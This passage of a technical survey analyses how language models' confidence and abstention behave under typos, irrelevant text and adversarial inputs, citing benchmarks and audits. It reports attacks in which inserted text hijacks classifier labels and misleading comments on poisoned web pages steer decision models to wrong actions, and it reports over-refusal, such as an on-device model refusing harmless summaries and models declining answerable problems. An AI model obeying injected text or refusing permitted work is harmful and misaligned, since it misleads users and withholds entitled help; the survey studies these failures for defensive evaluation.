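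The main test swapped neighbouring characters in school mathematics problems. The accuracy of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. The AUROC for error detection fell from 0.666 to 0.575. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133 without changing that AUROC.

Swapping characters can damage the numbers in a problem and so change the correct answer. The swaps left every number intact in 46% of the problems. Confidence had an AUROC of just 0.550 on those problems, so damaged numbers don't explain its poor performance.

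They also replaced words with real misspellings from a list kept by Wikipedia, which changed about 16% of the words and none of the numbers. The AUROC of confidence fell from 0.666 on clean problems to 0.633, a much smaller drop than with swapped characters. Oddly, LLaDA's accuracy was higher with the misspellings (76.5%) than on clean problems (56.0%). Misspellings are unlikely to have improved its arithmetic, so the two runs may have differed in some other way, which could explain part of the drop in AUROC.

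A safer comparison uses only the misspelt problems. On these, a *readout* of the model's hidden features detected errors with an AUROC of 0.781, against 0.633 for the model's confidence. To build the readout, Yadav and colleagues averaged the features of the answer's tokens and fitted a simple classifier to these averages on 200 problems with known answers. The features therefore contained information about the model's errors that was missing from its confidence.

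With swapped characters, they compared the readout with scores that need extra answers.

| Score | Extra answers | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0 | 0.575 |
| Readout of hidden features | 0 | 0.665 |
| Self-consistency | 1 | 0.711 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.791 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 0.842 |

Self-consistency beat the readout even with only one extra answer. In that case it only records whether the two answers agree, so an AUROC of 0.711 means that they agreed about 42 percentage points more often when the first answer was right than when it was wrong. Self-consistency may have beaten semantic entropy because it evaluates the answer the system returned and not just the spread of all the answers.

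A classifier fitted to the same hidden features to detect typos separated clean problems from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.986. When Yadav and colleagues used its score to find wrong answers among the altered problems, the AUROC was 0.548. All of those problems had typos, so the score could have helped only if the model was more likely to fail on problems with worse damage. In one version of the test, the score had a calibration error of 0.012, the lowest of all the scores they compared. A score can achieve this by giving every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy, but that doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

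The readout has limits too. When fitted once on mathematics, it still worked for several other kinds of typo, but it hardly helped on science questions until it was refitted. Across eleven benchmarks, it helped on five and made one clearly worse. Even on the altered mathematics problems, a system that used the readout to choose which half to answer would have been right 50.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% using confidence.

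Yadav and colleagues argue that typos harm the confidence of diffusion models more than that of ordinary ones. Under typos, the two ordinary models they tested had higher AUROCs (0.628 and 0.612) than the diffusion models. But one of the two, Llama 3, also had the largest drop, from 0.741 on clean problems, and its advantage over LLaDA under typos could be due to chance.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

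Adding irrelevant text to a problem can lead a model to the wrong answer, even though the facts stay the same. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each that added a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. He gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request for an explanation, and ran each of the four combinations five times per model.

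The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points overall. Another model graded most of the answers, but the loss was larger on the answers that a fixed rule could grade, at 21 points.

| Measure | Clean problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning right | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Explanation present | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 0.859 | 0.846 |

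The passage damaged the reasoning without making it look any less complete. In the table, 84.6% of responses given with the passage had an answer that followed from the reasoning, but only 49.1% had the right answer. So in at least 35.5% of all responses, or about 70% of the wrong ones, a wrong answer followed from the reasoning. A check on whether the reasoning supports the answer would accept these responses.

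Models that reason at length by default were more accurate, but the irrelevant passage reduced their accuracy by about as much as it did for the others. To measure how consistently each model repeated its answers, Akimitsu counted how many times the answer changed over five runs, divided by five and subtracted the result from one. With the irrelevant passage, this index fell by 0.015 for models that reason by default and rose by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. He concludes that the second group settles on a single wrong answer while the first keeps changing its answers. But the second group had only five models, and the index counts repeated right answers as well as repeated wrong ones.

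Akimitsu's measure also differs from the self-consistency that Yadav and colleagues measured, because Akimitsu ran the models at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, it should return the first in all five runs. With random sampling, the answers would split almost evenly and show the model's uncertainty.

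The paper's title refers to the models' ratings of how hard each problem was. On a scale of one to ten, they rated the problems with irrelevant passages 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The models gave these ratings without solving the problems, so the ratings don't measure confidence in an answer. The passages lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on problems that a model had rated as easy, but by only 6.1 points on those it had rated as hard. Part of this gap arises because the models had never solved 42% of the hard-rated problems even without the passages, so their accuracy on those could not fall.

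### When every sample agrees

Altered inputs produced the strongest responses in typo classifiers and in distances between hidden features. The typo classifiers were almost useless for finding wrong answers, at least among inputs that all had typos. Comparing several answers was the best way to find errors, followed by a readout fitted on right and wrong answers. Sequence likelihood was weaker, and its inverse, output perplexity, missed some unfamiliar sources. Spilled energy found errors on some benchmarks, but nobody has shown how it responds to altered inputs.

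Agreement between samples helps detect errors when the wrong answers differ from each other. Swapped characters can give a model several ways to misread a problem, and random sampling may produce a different misreading each time. But deleting "not" leaves a clear, grammatical statement with only one natural reading. Ten sampled explanations of the altered message could all say that yesterday's orders were affected. Semantic entropy would then be 0 and self-consistency would be 1, the best possible score on both.

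More samples would not help, because each starts from the same incomplete message. Checking the shop's order records or asking the customer would reveal the mistake.

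## Tests of assistants: when they abstain and what their confidence reveals

An assistant will ask a customer for more information, such as details of yesterday's orders, only if something in the message or in its own output prompts it to. Researchers test whether models abstain when they should by giving them questions they should decline, questions they should answer, or both. The number of refusals is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were correct.

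### Medical questions with facts removed

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private set with five levels of difficulty. They varied the questions by removing information needed for the answer and by adding an option to abstain.

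Removing information needed to answer a question changes the correct response. A medical question may have one right option when it includes the patient's test results and no defensible option without them. If the missing facts were essential, the model should decline to answer. An intact question has an answer, so declining it gives up the chance of a correct response, although that may still be better than a wrong one.

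The study measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which Kalita and Singh used for their no-flip certificate. Here the method produces a set of options, and its threshold is chosen so that the set contains the right option for a given share of questions, such as 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty. Machcha and colleagues build the sets in two standard ways. LAC keeps every option whose probability is above a fixed level, while APS adds options from most to least probable until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. A LAC level of 0.10 keeps two of them. An APS level of 0.95 keeps three, because the top two total only 0.90.

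Larger APS sets were associated with more abstention and lower accuracy in every condition, and removing information strengthened both associations. Larger LAC sets were also associated with lower accuracy, but their association with abstention depended on the prompt. It was positive when the models answered directly, but zero or slightly negative on the easier questions when they wrote out their reasoning first.

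Machcha and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report in the abstract that the link between uncertainty and abstention strengthens with difficulty, but in their detailed results it weakens with difficulty when the models write out their reasoning. They also report that models show more uncertainty when they can abstain. Part of that effect could be arithmetic, because an extra option allows the sets to be larger.

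Both kinds of set depend only on the option probabilities, so, like MSP, they miss any typos that leave those probabilities unchanged.

### An extra option that models choose

Giving a model the option to abstain can itself cause it to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as an option to 1,000 logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had an answer. The current version tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

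The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, on the harder of two problem sets, where it chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. The same option made little difference on four-answer multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, for example, the models chose it for only 0.6% to 2.5% of the questions.

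Ling and colleagues then removed the option and asked the declined true-or-false questions again. The models got about 66% right, which the paper treats as evidence that they could have answered all along. But guessing gets half of such questions right. If a model can solve a share k of the declined questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2,

which equals 0.66 when k is 0.32. On this simple account, the models could solve about a third of the questions they had declined and were guessing on the other two-thirds. By the benchmark's labels every refusal was wrong, but on most of these questions the models had little to offer.

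The results were similar for the models' written reasoning. Ling and colleagues used another model to work out which conclusion the reasoning supported. The reasoning supported the right answer for 40.6% of the declined questions and the wrong one for 37.4%, so when it reached "true" or "false", it was right only about 52% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the second model often misread the reasoning even when the models being tested had no "Unknown" option.

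Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But in their example, a model writes that it cannot determine the answer and picks "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty", which an uncertain model might well do with only three words to choose from.

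Other results also suggest that some of the uncertainty was real. The models abstained more often on problems that needed more steps, and much more often on separate problems for which "Unknown" was the right answer. But the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps, so difficulty doesn't explain all the abstentions. The models' reasons for abstaining were also poor. When asked whether the fault lay with them or with the question, they chose the question in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question was answerable.

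The customer-message assistant has two labels. Adding "unsure" as a third might make it decline messages it now labels correctly, whether or not they contain typos. A designer would have to measure how often this happens before treating "unsure" as a warning.

### Questions that should go unanswered

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, tests for the opposite failure, answering when one should decline. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, is out of date, lacks context or leaves the user's intention unclear. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight.

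By design, declining is the correct response to all these questions. The benchmark defines declining broadly, so a reply can count as declining if it asks for the dog's weight or answers only part of a question. The main measure is *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. The benchmark's first results date from June 2025 and cover models such as GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. These are well behind current models, so the scores may not describe today's assistants.

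Comparing a model with the one it was trained from may be more reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for two models trained to reason at length. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one and solved the problem anyway. Sometimes their reasoning expressed doubt but their final answer did not. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse, while the results for o1 were mixed. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model abstain without causing many more wrong refusals.

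Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. If it were equally likely to err in either direction, a true recall of R would appear as

0.88R + 0.12(1 − R) = 0.12 + 0.76R.

Differences between models would then look about a quarter smaller than they are, and a model that never abstained would score 12%. The near-zero scores on MediQ show that the errors were not spread that evenly, at least on this dataset.

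Ling and colleagues found that models abstained too often, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that they abstained too rarely, but the two tests used different instructions as well as different models. One test includes a word for abstaining among the permitted answers, while the other leaves the model to point out the problem itself. A refusal rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and it may not carry over to an assistant with different instructions.

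These benchmarks also make it easy to notice that information is missing. *AbstentionBench* creates some of its mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. The missing "not" in the customer message leaves no such obvious gap, so an assistant could decline every unanswerable question in the benchmark and still state that yesterday's orders were affected. Conversely, some questions in the benchmark are unanswerable only because the answer changed after the model's training, so an assistant with web search could answer them.

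### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Some models run on people's phones and laptops, where typically nothing checks the answer before the user sees it. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to outside developers. Apple's published results concern specialised versions that developers can't use. The auditors used the confidence the model states in its output, from 0 to 100, and counted 80 or more as confident. They gave the same questions to three other small models.

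| Measure | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Factual answers both confident and wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False-premise questions answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless summaries refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries judged faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

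On factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8, and its calibration error was 70.1 points. Because its confidence hardly varied, the error is close to the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which puts accuracy at about 29%. Its AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. None of the other models had a much higher AUROC.

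The false-premise test had 110 questions, including some about properties of things that do not exist. The right response is to decline to answer or to correct the premise. The Apple model did so for 34 questions and confidently answered the other 76. It declined only one of 150 ordinary questions, so it was not cautious in general.

On summaries, the model had the opposite fault and wrongly refused 57 of 310 harmless texts. Apple offers a more permissive setting for such tasks, but it changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts. When the model did write a summary, GPT-4o-mini rated it the most faithful of the four, though no person checked the ratings.

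Pandey and colleagues argue that no single setting could fix both faults, since more caution would cause more refusals of harmless texts and less caution would cause more invented answers. This assumes that both faults depend on the same mechanism, but the audit doesn't rule out that a content filter is blocking the summaries for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

The audit's rates also don't show how often users will encounter either fault, because that depends on what they ask. In the test, 34 of the 35 refusals to answer a question were correct. But suppose only 20 of every 1,000 everyday questions had a false premise. At the same rates, the model would correctly decline about six of those 20 and wrongly decline six or seven of the other 980, so about half of its refusals would be mistakes.

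### Confident answers that look alike

A user could still be safe if wrong answers looked different from right ones. To test this, Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 short answers with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They compared 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

The largest difference on any feature had an absolute *Cliff's delta* of 0.052. This statistic is the chance that a random right answer has a higher value than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it has a lower value. It equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0.052 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.526. A simple classifier using all 15 features reached 0.548.

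The 95% interval for the classifier's AUROC runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes 0.5, so the paper is not quite right to call the result statistically indistinguishable from chance. The test established only that the AUROC is below 0.60, the lowest value the auditors would consider useful. The auditors also state that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than any other model's, but their figure for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.542. The practical conclusion still holds, because an AUROC of 0.55 is too low to be useful.

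Only 5% of the wrong answers came from false-premise questions, so the result mostly describes short answers to factual questions. Such answers leave little room for hedging or differences in length. The comparison also excludes the meaning of the answers, which a reader who knows the subject can use to judge them.

Pandey and colleagues studied these features to find out whether users can spot confident *wrong* answers. But the 858 confident right answers matter just as much for the misspelt customer message, where the label is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a confident answer is right are

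(P(right) / P(wrong)) × (P(confident | right) / P(confident | wrong)).

If the model is confident in nearly everything, the second ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A stated confidence of 99% then gives no reason to trust or distrust the answer. An assistant with such a model may label the misspelt message correctly, but it would be just as confident if it had labelled the message wrongly.

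This conclusion applies to confidence that a model states in words. The 99% in the running example could instead be the probability the model assigns to the label, which may be more informative. Apple's interface doesn't provide probabilities, so the audit couldn't compare the two. The audit also didn't alter any inputs, so it can't show whether typos would have changed the stated confidence.

### What five samples recover and what they cost

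The auditors next looked for a warning that a developer could compute without access to the model's internals. They tested several signals on trivia and school mathematics, including one that compares how often the model hedges with how often it checks its work. These are the signals' AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Signal | Answers needed | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
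| Hedging compared with checking | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement between samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The length of the response helped only in mathematics, perhaps because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Agreement between samples was the best signal for both tasks, as it was in the tests by Yadav and colleagues.

Pandey and colleagues then built a wrapper that draws five answers to each question and abstains if they disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, it cut the number of confidently invented answers from 57 (75.0%) to 2 (2.6%). On 103 factual questions, accuracy on the questions answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the share answered fell to 28.2%.

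| Factual questions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the wrapper | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the wrapper | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The reported percentages imply that the wrapper stopped 54 wrong answers but also withheld 20 of the 44 right ones. The model's stated confidence is high for almost every answer, so it was probably high for nearly all of those 20. A method for stopping confident errors can therefore also deprive users of close to half of the right answers.

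The wrapper withheld 72% of the factual answers, so some of the improvement on false premises could come from how often it withheld answers in general. Withholding the same share of the false-premise answers at random would have cut the inventions only to about 21%, so frequent withholding alone doesn't explain the drop to 2.6%. The model's inventions about things that don't exist probably varied from sample to sample, whereas explanations of the altered customer message could all agree.

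The selective accuracy is also uncertain, since 24 right answers out of 29 give a standard 95% interval of about 65% to 92%. The auditors report only one setting of the wrapper, but a designer could accept more disagreement among the samples to answer more questions. Five samples take about five times as much computation as one, which uses more battery power on a phone.

An audit of a shipped model is closer to everyday use than a benchmark of research models, but the audit by Pandey and colleagues has gaps. They did not record the version of the model or the operating system, and an update may already have changed the rates. They asked benchmark questions, although they describe summarising as the model's intended task. They also did not observe any users, so they can't say how many people would believe a wrong answer or be harmed by it.

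### Classifiers behind a confidence threshold

Other systems return a probability for each permitted label, and a program acts on the most probable label unless the system's confidence is too low. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems that sort news articles into four topics. They inserted text meant to change the system's answer without changing the correct topic, which makes the perturbation label-preserving. The answer often changed to the one the attacker wanted, which they call a *hijack*.

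On four of the five systems, hijacked answers tended to have lower confidence than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. On the fifth, the AUROC was 0.55. Yao and colleagues then set a threshold so that at most 5% of clean answers would raise an alarm. These are the results for the three systems they reached through a provider's interface.

| System | Articles hijacked | Hijacks missed | Hijacks missed, harder condition |
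|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% |

Confidence scores can have a good AUROC even when a usable threshold catches no hijacked messages, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90 of 100 clean messages have a confidence of 100%, and the other ten are spread from 60% to 69%. Ten hijacked messages all have a confidence of 80%. Each has lower confidence than 90 of the 100 clean messages, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms can't be higher than 65%, so it misses every hijacked message.

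The real thresholds were similar, at 62% to 70% confidence. In the harder condition, confidence still tended to be lower for hijacked answers than for clean ones (AUROC 0.70 to 0.79), but the threshold stopped almost none of the hijacked answers. The share it missed in the ordinary condition is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the three systems range from 21% to 100% and the researchers chose this measure after fixing their analysis plans. In all four runs, however, the threshold missed between 42% and 76% of hijacked answers.

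Checking whether answers agreed would not have helped much either. In the harder condition, a second model chose the same wrong label for 99% to 100% of the hijacks, and so did the original model when the researchers reworded the question.

An appendix to the paper compares altered articles whose label changed with those whose label stayed the same. Four systems were less confident in the changed labels, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.83, so confidence could partly detect errors among the altered inputs. The comparison is imperfect because the systems also mislabelled 10% to 22% of the clean articles, which means an unchanged label was not always right.

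An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with models that answer questions about images.

### Right decisions that survive at a lower probability

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, sorted altered cases by whether the model still made the right decision and how that decision's probability changed. They studied four decision models, which choose an action and return its probability without writing any reasoning. The models had to click the right button on 1,440 artificial web pages with simple arithmetic tasks. Each page also had two poisoned versions, here called A and B, each with a misleading comment. The comments did not change the task, the data or the right answer.

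The table covers only the tasks each model got right on the clean page. "Lower" means the right action had a lower probability than on the clean page.

| Model and comment | Right, not lower | Right, lower | Wrong, below 80% confidence | Wrong, 80% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, A | 1.3% | 37.3% | 15.2% | 46.2% |
| Jev 1.13, B | 2.6% | 33.9% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
| Jev 1.14, A | 12.9% | 69.6% | 9.1% | 8.4% |
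| Jev 1.14, B | 3.0% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 49.9% |
| Luna Decisions, A | 7.5% | 32.5% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| Luna Decisions, B | 2.6% | 50.0% | 39.8% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft Decision-1, A | 2.4% | 43.1% | 8.2% | 46.3% |
| Microsoft Decision-1, B | 5.1% | 36.1% | 18.6% | 40.3% |

Even when the decision stayed right, its probability fell in 81% to 97% of cases. A deployed system could not measure that fall because it never sees the clean page. The table also counts falls of any size, so it doesn't show how many right decisions would have dropped below a threshold.

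We can calculate this for Jev 1.13 from other counts in the paper. At an 80% threshold, the system would have accepted the following decisions, now including those on tasks that the model got wrong on the clean page.

| Page | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,242 of 1,365 (91%) | 9 of 75 (12%) |
| Comment A | 228 of 530 (43%) | 696 of 910 (76%) |
| Comment B | 114 of 527 (22%) | 586 of 913 (64%) |

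The threshold works well on clean pages. On poisoned pages, it accepts a larger share of the wrong decisions than of the right ones. More than half of the right decisions raise an alarm, which counts as a false alarm when the goal is to detect errors. Raising the threshold to 95% makes error detection worse. On pages with comment A, the share of errors among accepted decisions rises from 75% to 96%.

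All four models had a calibration error below 4% on clean pages, which gave no warning of how they would perform on poisoned pages. There, the models stayed confident while their accuracy fell, and their calibration error ranged from 6.9% to 52.8%.

The misspelt message is a milder case, since typos don't push a model toward a particular wrong answer. Every poisoned page attacked a short arithmetic task, so the rates don't estimate how often decision models fail in ordinary browsing. They do show that a threshold that works on clean inputs can have the opposite effect on altered ones.

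Li and colleagues also tested whether a little reasoning would help. On 96 poisoned pages, Luna Decisions was right 38.5% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base, reached 95.8% using fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average. Li and colleagues credit this gain to reasoning, but the chat model already reached 68.8% without it. More than half of the gain came with the switch to the chat interface. The rest came with reasoning, which had reduced abstention in *AbstentionBench* but here helped the model choose the right action. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

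## Choosing a policy when no score gives a warning

Thresholds, extra samples and slower models all have drawbacks, including that they block some right answers along with the wrong ones. To choose among them, a designer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is and how bad a refusal is.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 10 units, declining costs 1 and a right label costs nothing. If p is the chance that the label is right, answering has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Answering is therefore cheaper than declining when

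10(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.9.

If the penalty for an error is e and the penalty for declining is d, the system should answer when its chance of being right is above 1 − d/e. If the penalties are equal, this threshold is zero and the system should always answer. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) traces this treatment of explicit rejection penalties to Chow's 1970 work. The rule depends only on the chance of being right, so an unusual input matters only if it changes that chance.

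In an invented example, a system correctly labels 980 of 1,000 altered messages, and the alterations don't affect its confidence score.

| Policy | Wrong labels sent | Messages declined | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Add a check that stops 12 errors and 40 right answers | 8 | 52 | 132 |

Stopping an error reduces the penalty by 9 units, because an abstention carries a penalty of 1 and an error carries 10. Stopping a right answer adds 1 unit. The check stops 12 errors and 40 right answers per 1,000 messages, so it reduces the total penalty by 9 × 12 − 40 = 68 units, or 0.068 per message, before computing costs. If it needs ten extra runs per message, each run has to cost less than 0.0068 units for the check to be worthwhile.

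Leaving aside the extra computing, a check is therefore worth using if more than one in ten of the answers it stops are wrong. Here, 12 of the 52 stopped answers are wrong, or 23%. The five-sample wrapper tested on Apple's model would also easily meet this threshold, since 54 of the 74 factual answers it withheld were wrong.

### A separate price for the explanation

So far the example has considered only the labels. Now suppose that 147 of the 980 correctly labelled messages get a faulty explanation, like the false sentence about yesterday's orders, and that each faulty explanation adds a penalty of 3 units. The total penalty for answering everything is then 200 + 441 = 641.

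The system could also send the label without an explanation. If each missing explanation counts as a loss of 0.2 units, this policy's total loss is 400 units, with 200 from wrong labels and 200 from missing explanations. Adding the check from the table would reduce the loss to about 322 units, again not counting computing.

Chow's reasoning applies to the explanation too. Leaving it out has a lower expected loss when the chance of a fault exceeds 0.2/3, or 6.7%, and in this example the chance is 14.7%.

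But the system has to identify which messages to treat this way. Suppose the 1,000 altered messages arrive among 9,000 clean ones, and only 2% of the clean ones would get a faulty explanation. Leaving out the explanation saves an average of 0.241 units on an altered message and loses 0.14 on a clean one. Doing this for all 10,000 messages would save 241 units on the altered ones and lose 1,260 on the clean ones.

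This policy therefore needs shift detection. A detector that flags 600 of the altered messages and 450 of the clean ones would save about 145 units and lose 63. A detector no better than chance, flagging 5% of each group, would save 12 and lose 63. Flagging an altered message is useful here even if the message was labelled correctly, although error detection would count that as a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that faulty explanations are as common among flagged altered messages as among unflagged ones, which could be wrong. A detector that responds to typos would flag many messages whose explanations are fine and would miss a neatly typed message that has lost only the word "not".

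### Whether to trust a right answer to an unusual input

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model to answer questions from short passages and tested it on five other collections of questions. It correctly answered 81% of the familiar questions, 40% to 48% of those in four of the new collections, and 18% of those in the fifth. They argue that declining every unfamiliar question would be too conservative, because the model often gets such questions right.

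Chow's rule complicates this argument. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a refusal, an answer with a 45% chance of being right has an expected penalty 5.5 times that of a refusal. Declining every unfamiliar question would then be better than answering every one. Answering them all would be better only if the penalty for an error were less than about 1.8 times the penalty for a refusal.

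The case for answering some of the questions is much stronger. Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a *calibrator*, to predict whether the model's answer was right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from one unfamiliar collection, and the test used a different unfamiliar collection. On an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the calibrator let the system answer 56.1% of them at 80% accuracy. At the same accuracy, the system could answer 48.2% using the top probability alone, and 74.9% with a perfect selector.

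The top probability did worse because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so no single threshold suits both.

Anthony and colleagues are more cautious in the supplement to their study of ink and colour charts. An alteration can hide or remove the evidence a decision depends on, so that the input no longer supports any reliable answer. The model may still produce the right label, but they write that "correctness by coincidence does not imply that the prediction is trustworthy". They would flag such inputs and discard the predictions. They also accept that alterations range from harmless to ruinous, with no agreed boundary between the two.

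A correct label incurs no loss even if the model reached it by luck, but the same method can fail when conditions change. For example, if 98% of garbled messages are urgent, an assistant that labels them all "urgent" without using their content is 98% accurate and passes the 0.9 threshold. If a new contact form then brings in garbled routine messages and the urgent share drops to 80%, accuracy also drops to 80%, and the average loss per answer is 2 units, twice the loss from declining. An assistant that relied on the words it could still read might keep its accuracy, but the two assistants would have had the same record before the change.

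Kamath and colleagues found something similar in their own system's errors. They examined 100 multi-step reasoning questions that the system had declined although its answer was right. In 65 of them, the passage contained only one plausible answer, which suggests that the model had guessed. They consider the calibrator's low confidence justified in those cases. Both papers therefore treat some right answers as suspect, and they differ mainly on what to do with the rest.

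A designer can test whether a correct answer was lucky by removing the evidence for it. If the assistant still marks the message "urgent" after someone deletes the complaint about the payment page, its original label is weak evidence that it understood the message. Anthony and Kamnitsas similarly painted out rulers to see whether the diagnosis changed.

The more permissive view suits the misspelt message, and customer support and search more generally, where a typo usually leaves the text readable, people can easily correct a mistake, and later events show which answers were wrong. The cautious view suits medical imaging, where ink can cover the relevant part of the image, labelled examples of each new artefact are scarce, and a specialist can take over. In the medical case, costs alone could justify abstaining. If an error costs 1,000 units and a specialist's reading costs 1, the accuracy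 threshold for answering rises to 99.9%. Answering all 1,000 inputs at 98% accuracy would cost 20,000 units, while declining them all would cost 1,000.

### Alarms on answers that are right

A system can also fail by raising alarms on correct answers. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, altered texts so that a tampering detector raised an alarm while the classifier it protected still gave the correct answer. The study covered three detectors and four datasets. On average, the detectors' accuracy fell by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points, while the classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points.

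In one test with 1,000 news stories, the detector flagged 685 (68.5%), and the classifier had labelled 673 of those correctly. The 50.4% given for this test in the paper's table of false-positive rates is how much the rate rose, not the share of stories flagged. With the weights used above, declining the flagged stories would save 9 × 12 units by avoiding the 12 wrong labels but lose 673 by withholding the correct ones, for a net loss of 565.

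Three people also saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and judged whether an attack was taking place. Their majority verdict matched the detector's on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts altered to fool the classifier and 87% of unaltered ones. These figures are rough because there were only 40 texts of each type.

Rusert counts the alarms as mistakes. That is right for error detection, but as shift detection the alarms were correct.

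Rusert's proposed defence checks the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm. With a cut-off of about 90% confidence, one detector's average accuracy on the news stories rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its detection of ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. However, a confident wrong label can now override the alarm.

### What each policy does with the misspelt message

The table compares six policies on the running example.

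| Policy | Trigger | Main cost | Result for the misspelt message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | A low probability for the top label | Some labelled examples | Sends the label and the false sentence |
| Refusal learned in training | The model's own decision to decline | Training, and little control afterwards | Depends on the training, and nobody can adjust it with a threshold |
| Consistency check | Disagreement between runs | One more run per sample | Sends both if the runs agree |
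| Feature-based shift detector | Unusual hidden features | Access to the model and a reference set | Withholds a right label if it raises an alarm |
| Conformal abstention | A score outside a certified range | Often hundreds of labelled examples | Sends both if the score is the 99% confidence |
| Partial answer or question | An alarm from another score, or a fixed rule | A less useful or slower reply | Can send the label without the false sentence |

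### When a higher threshold helps

A threshold of 0.9 on a model's reported probability follows Chow's rule only if the probability is accurate. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 15 chat models, the newest from the time of GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. Right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in the more accurate models.

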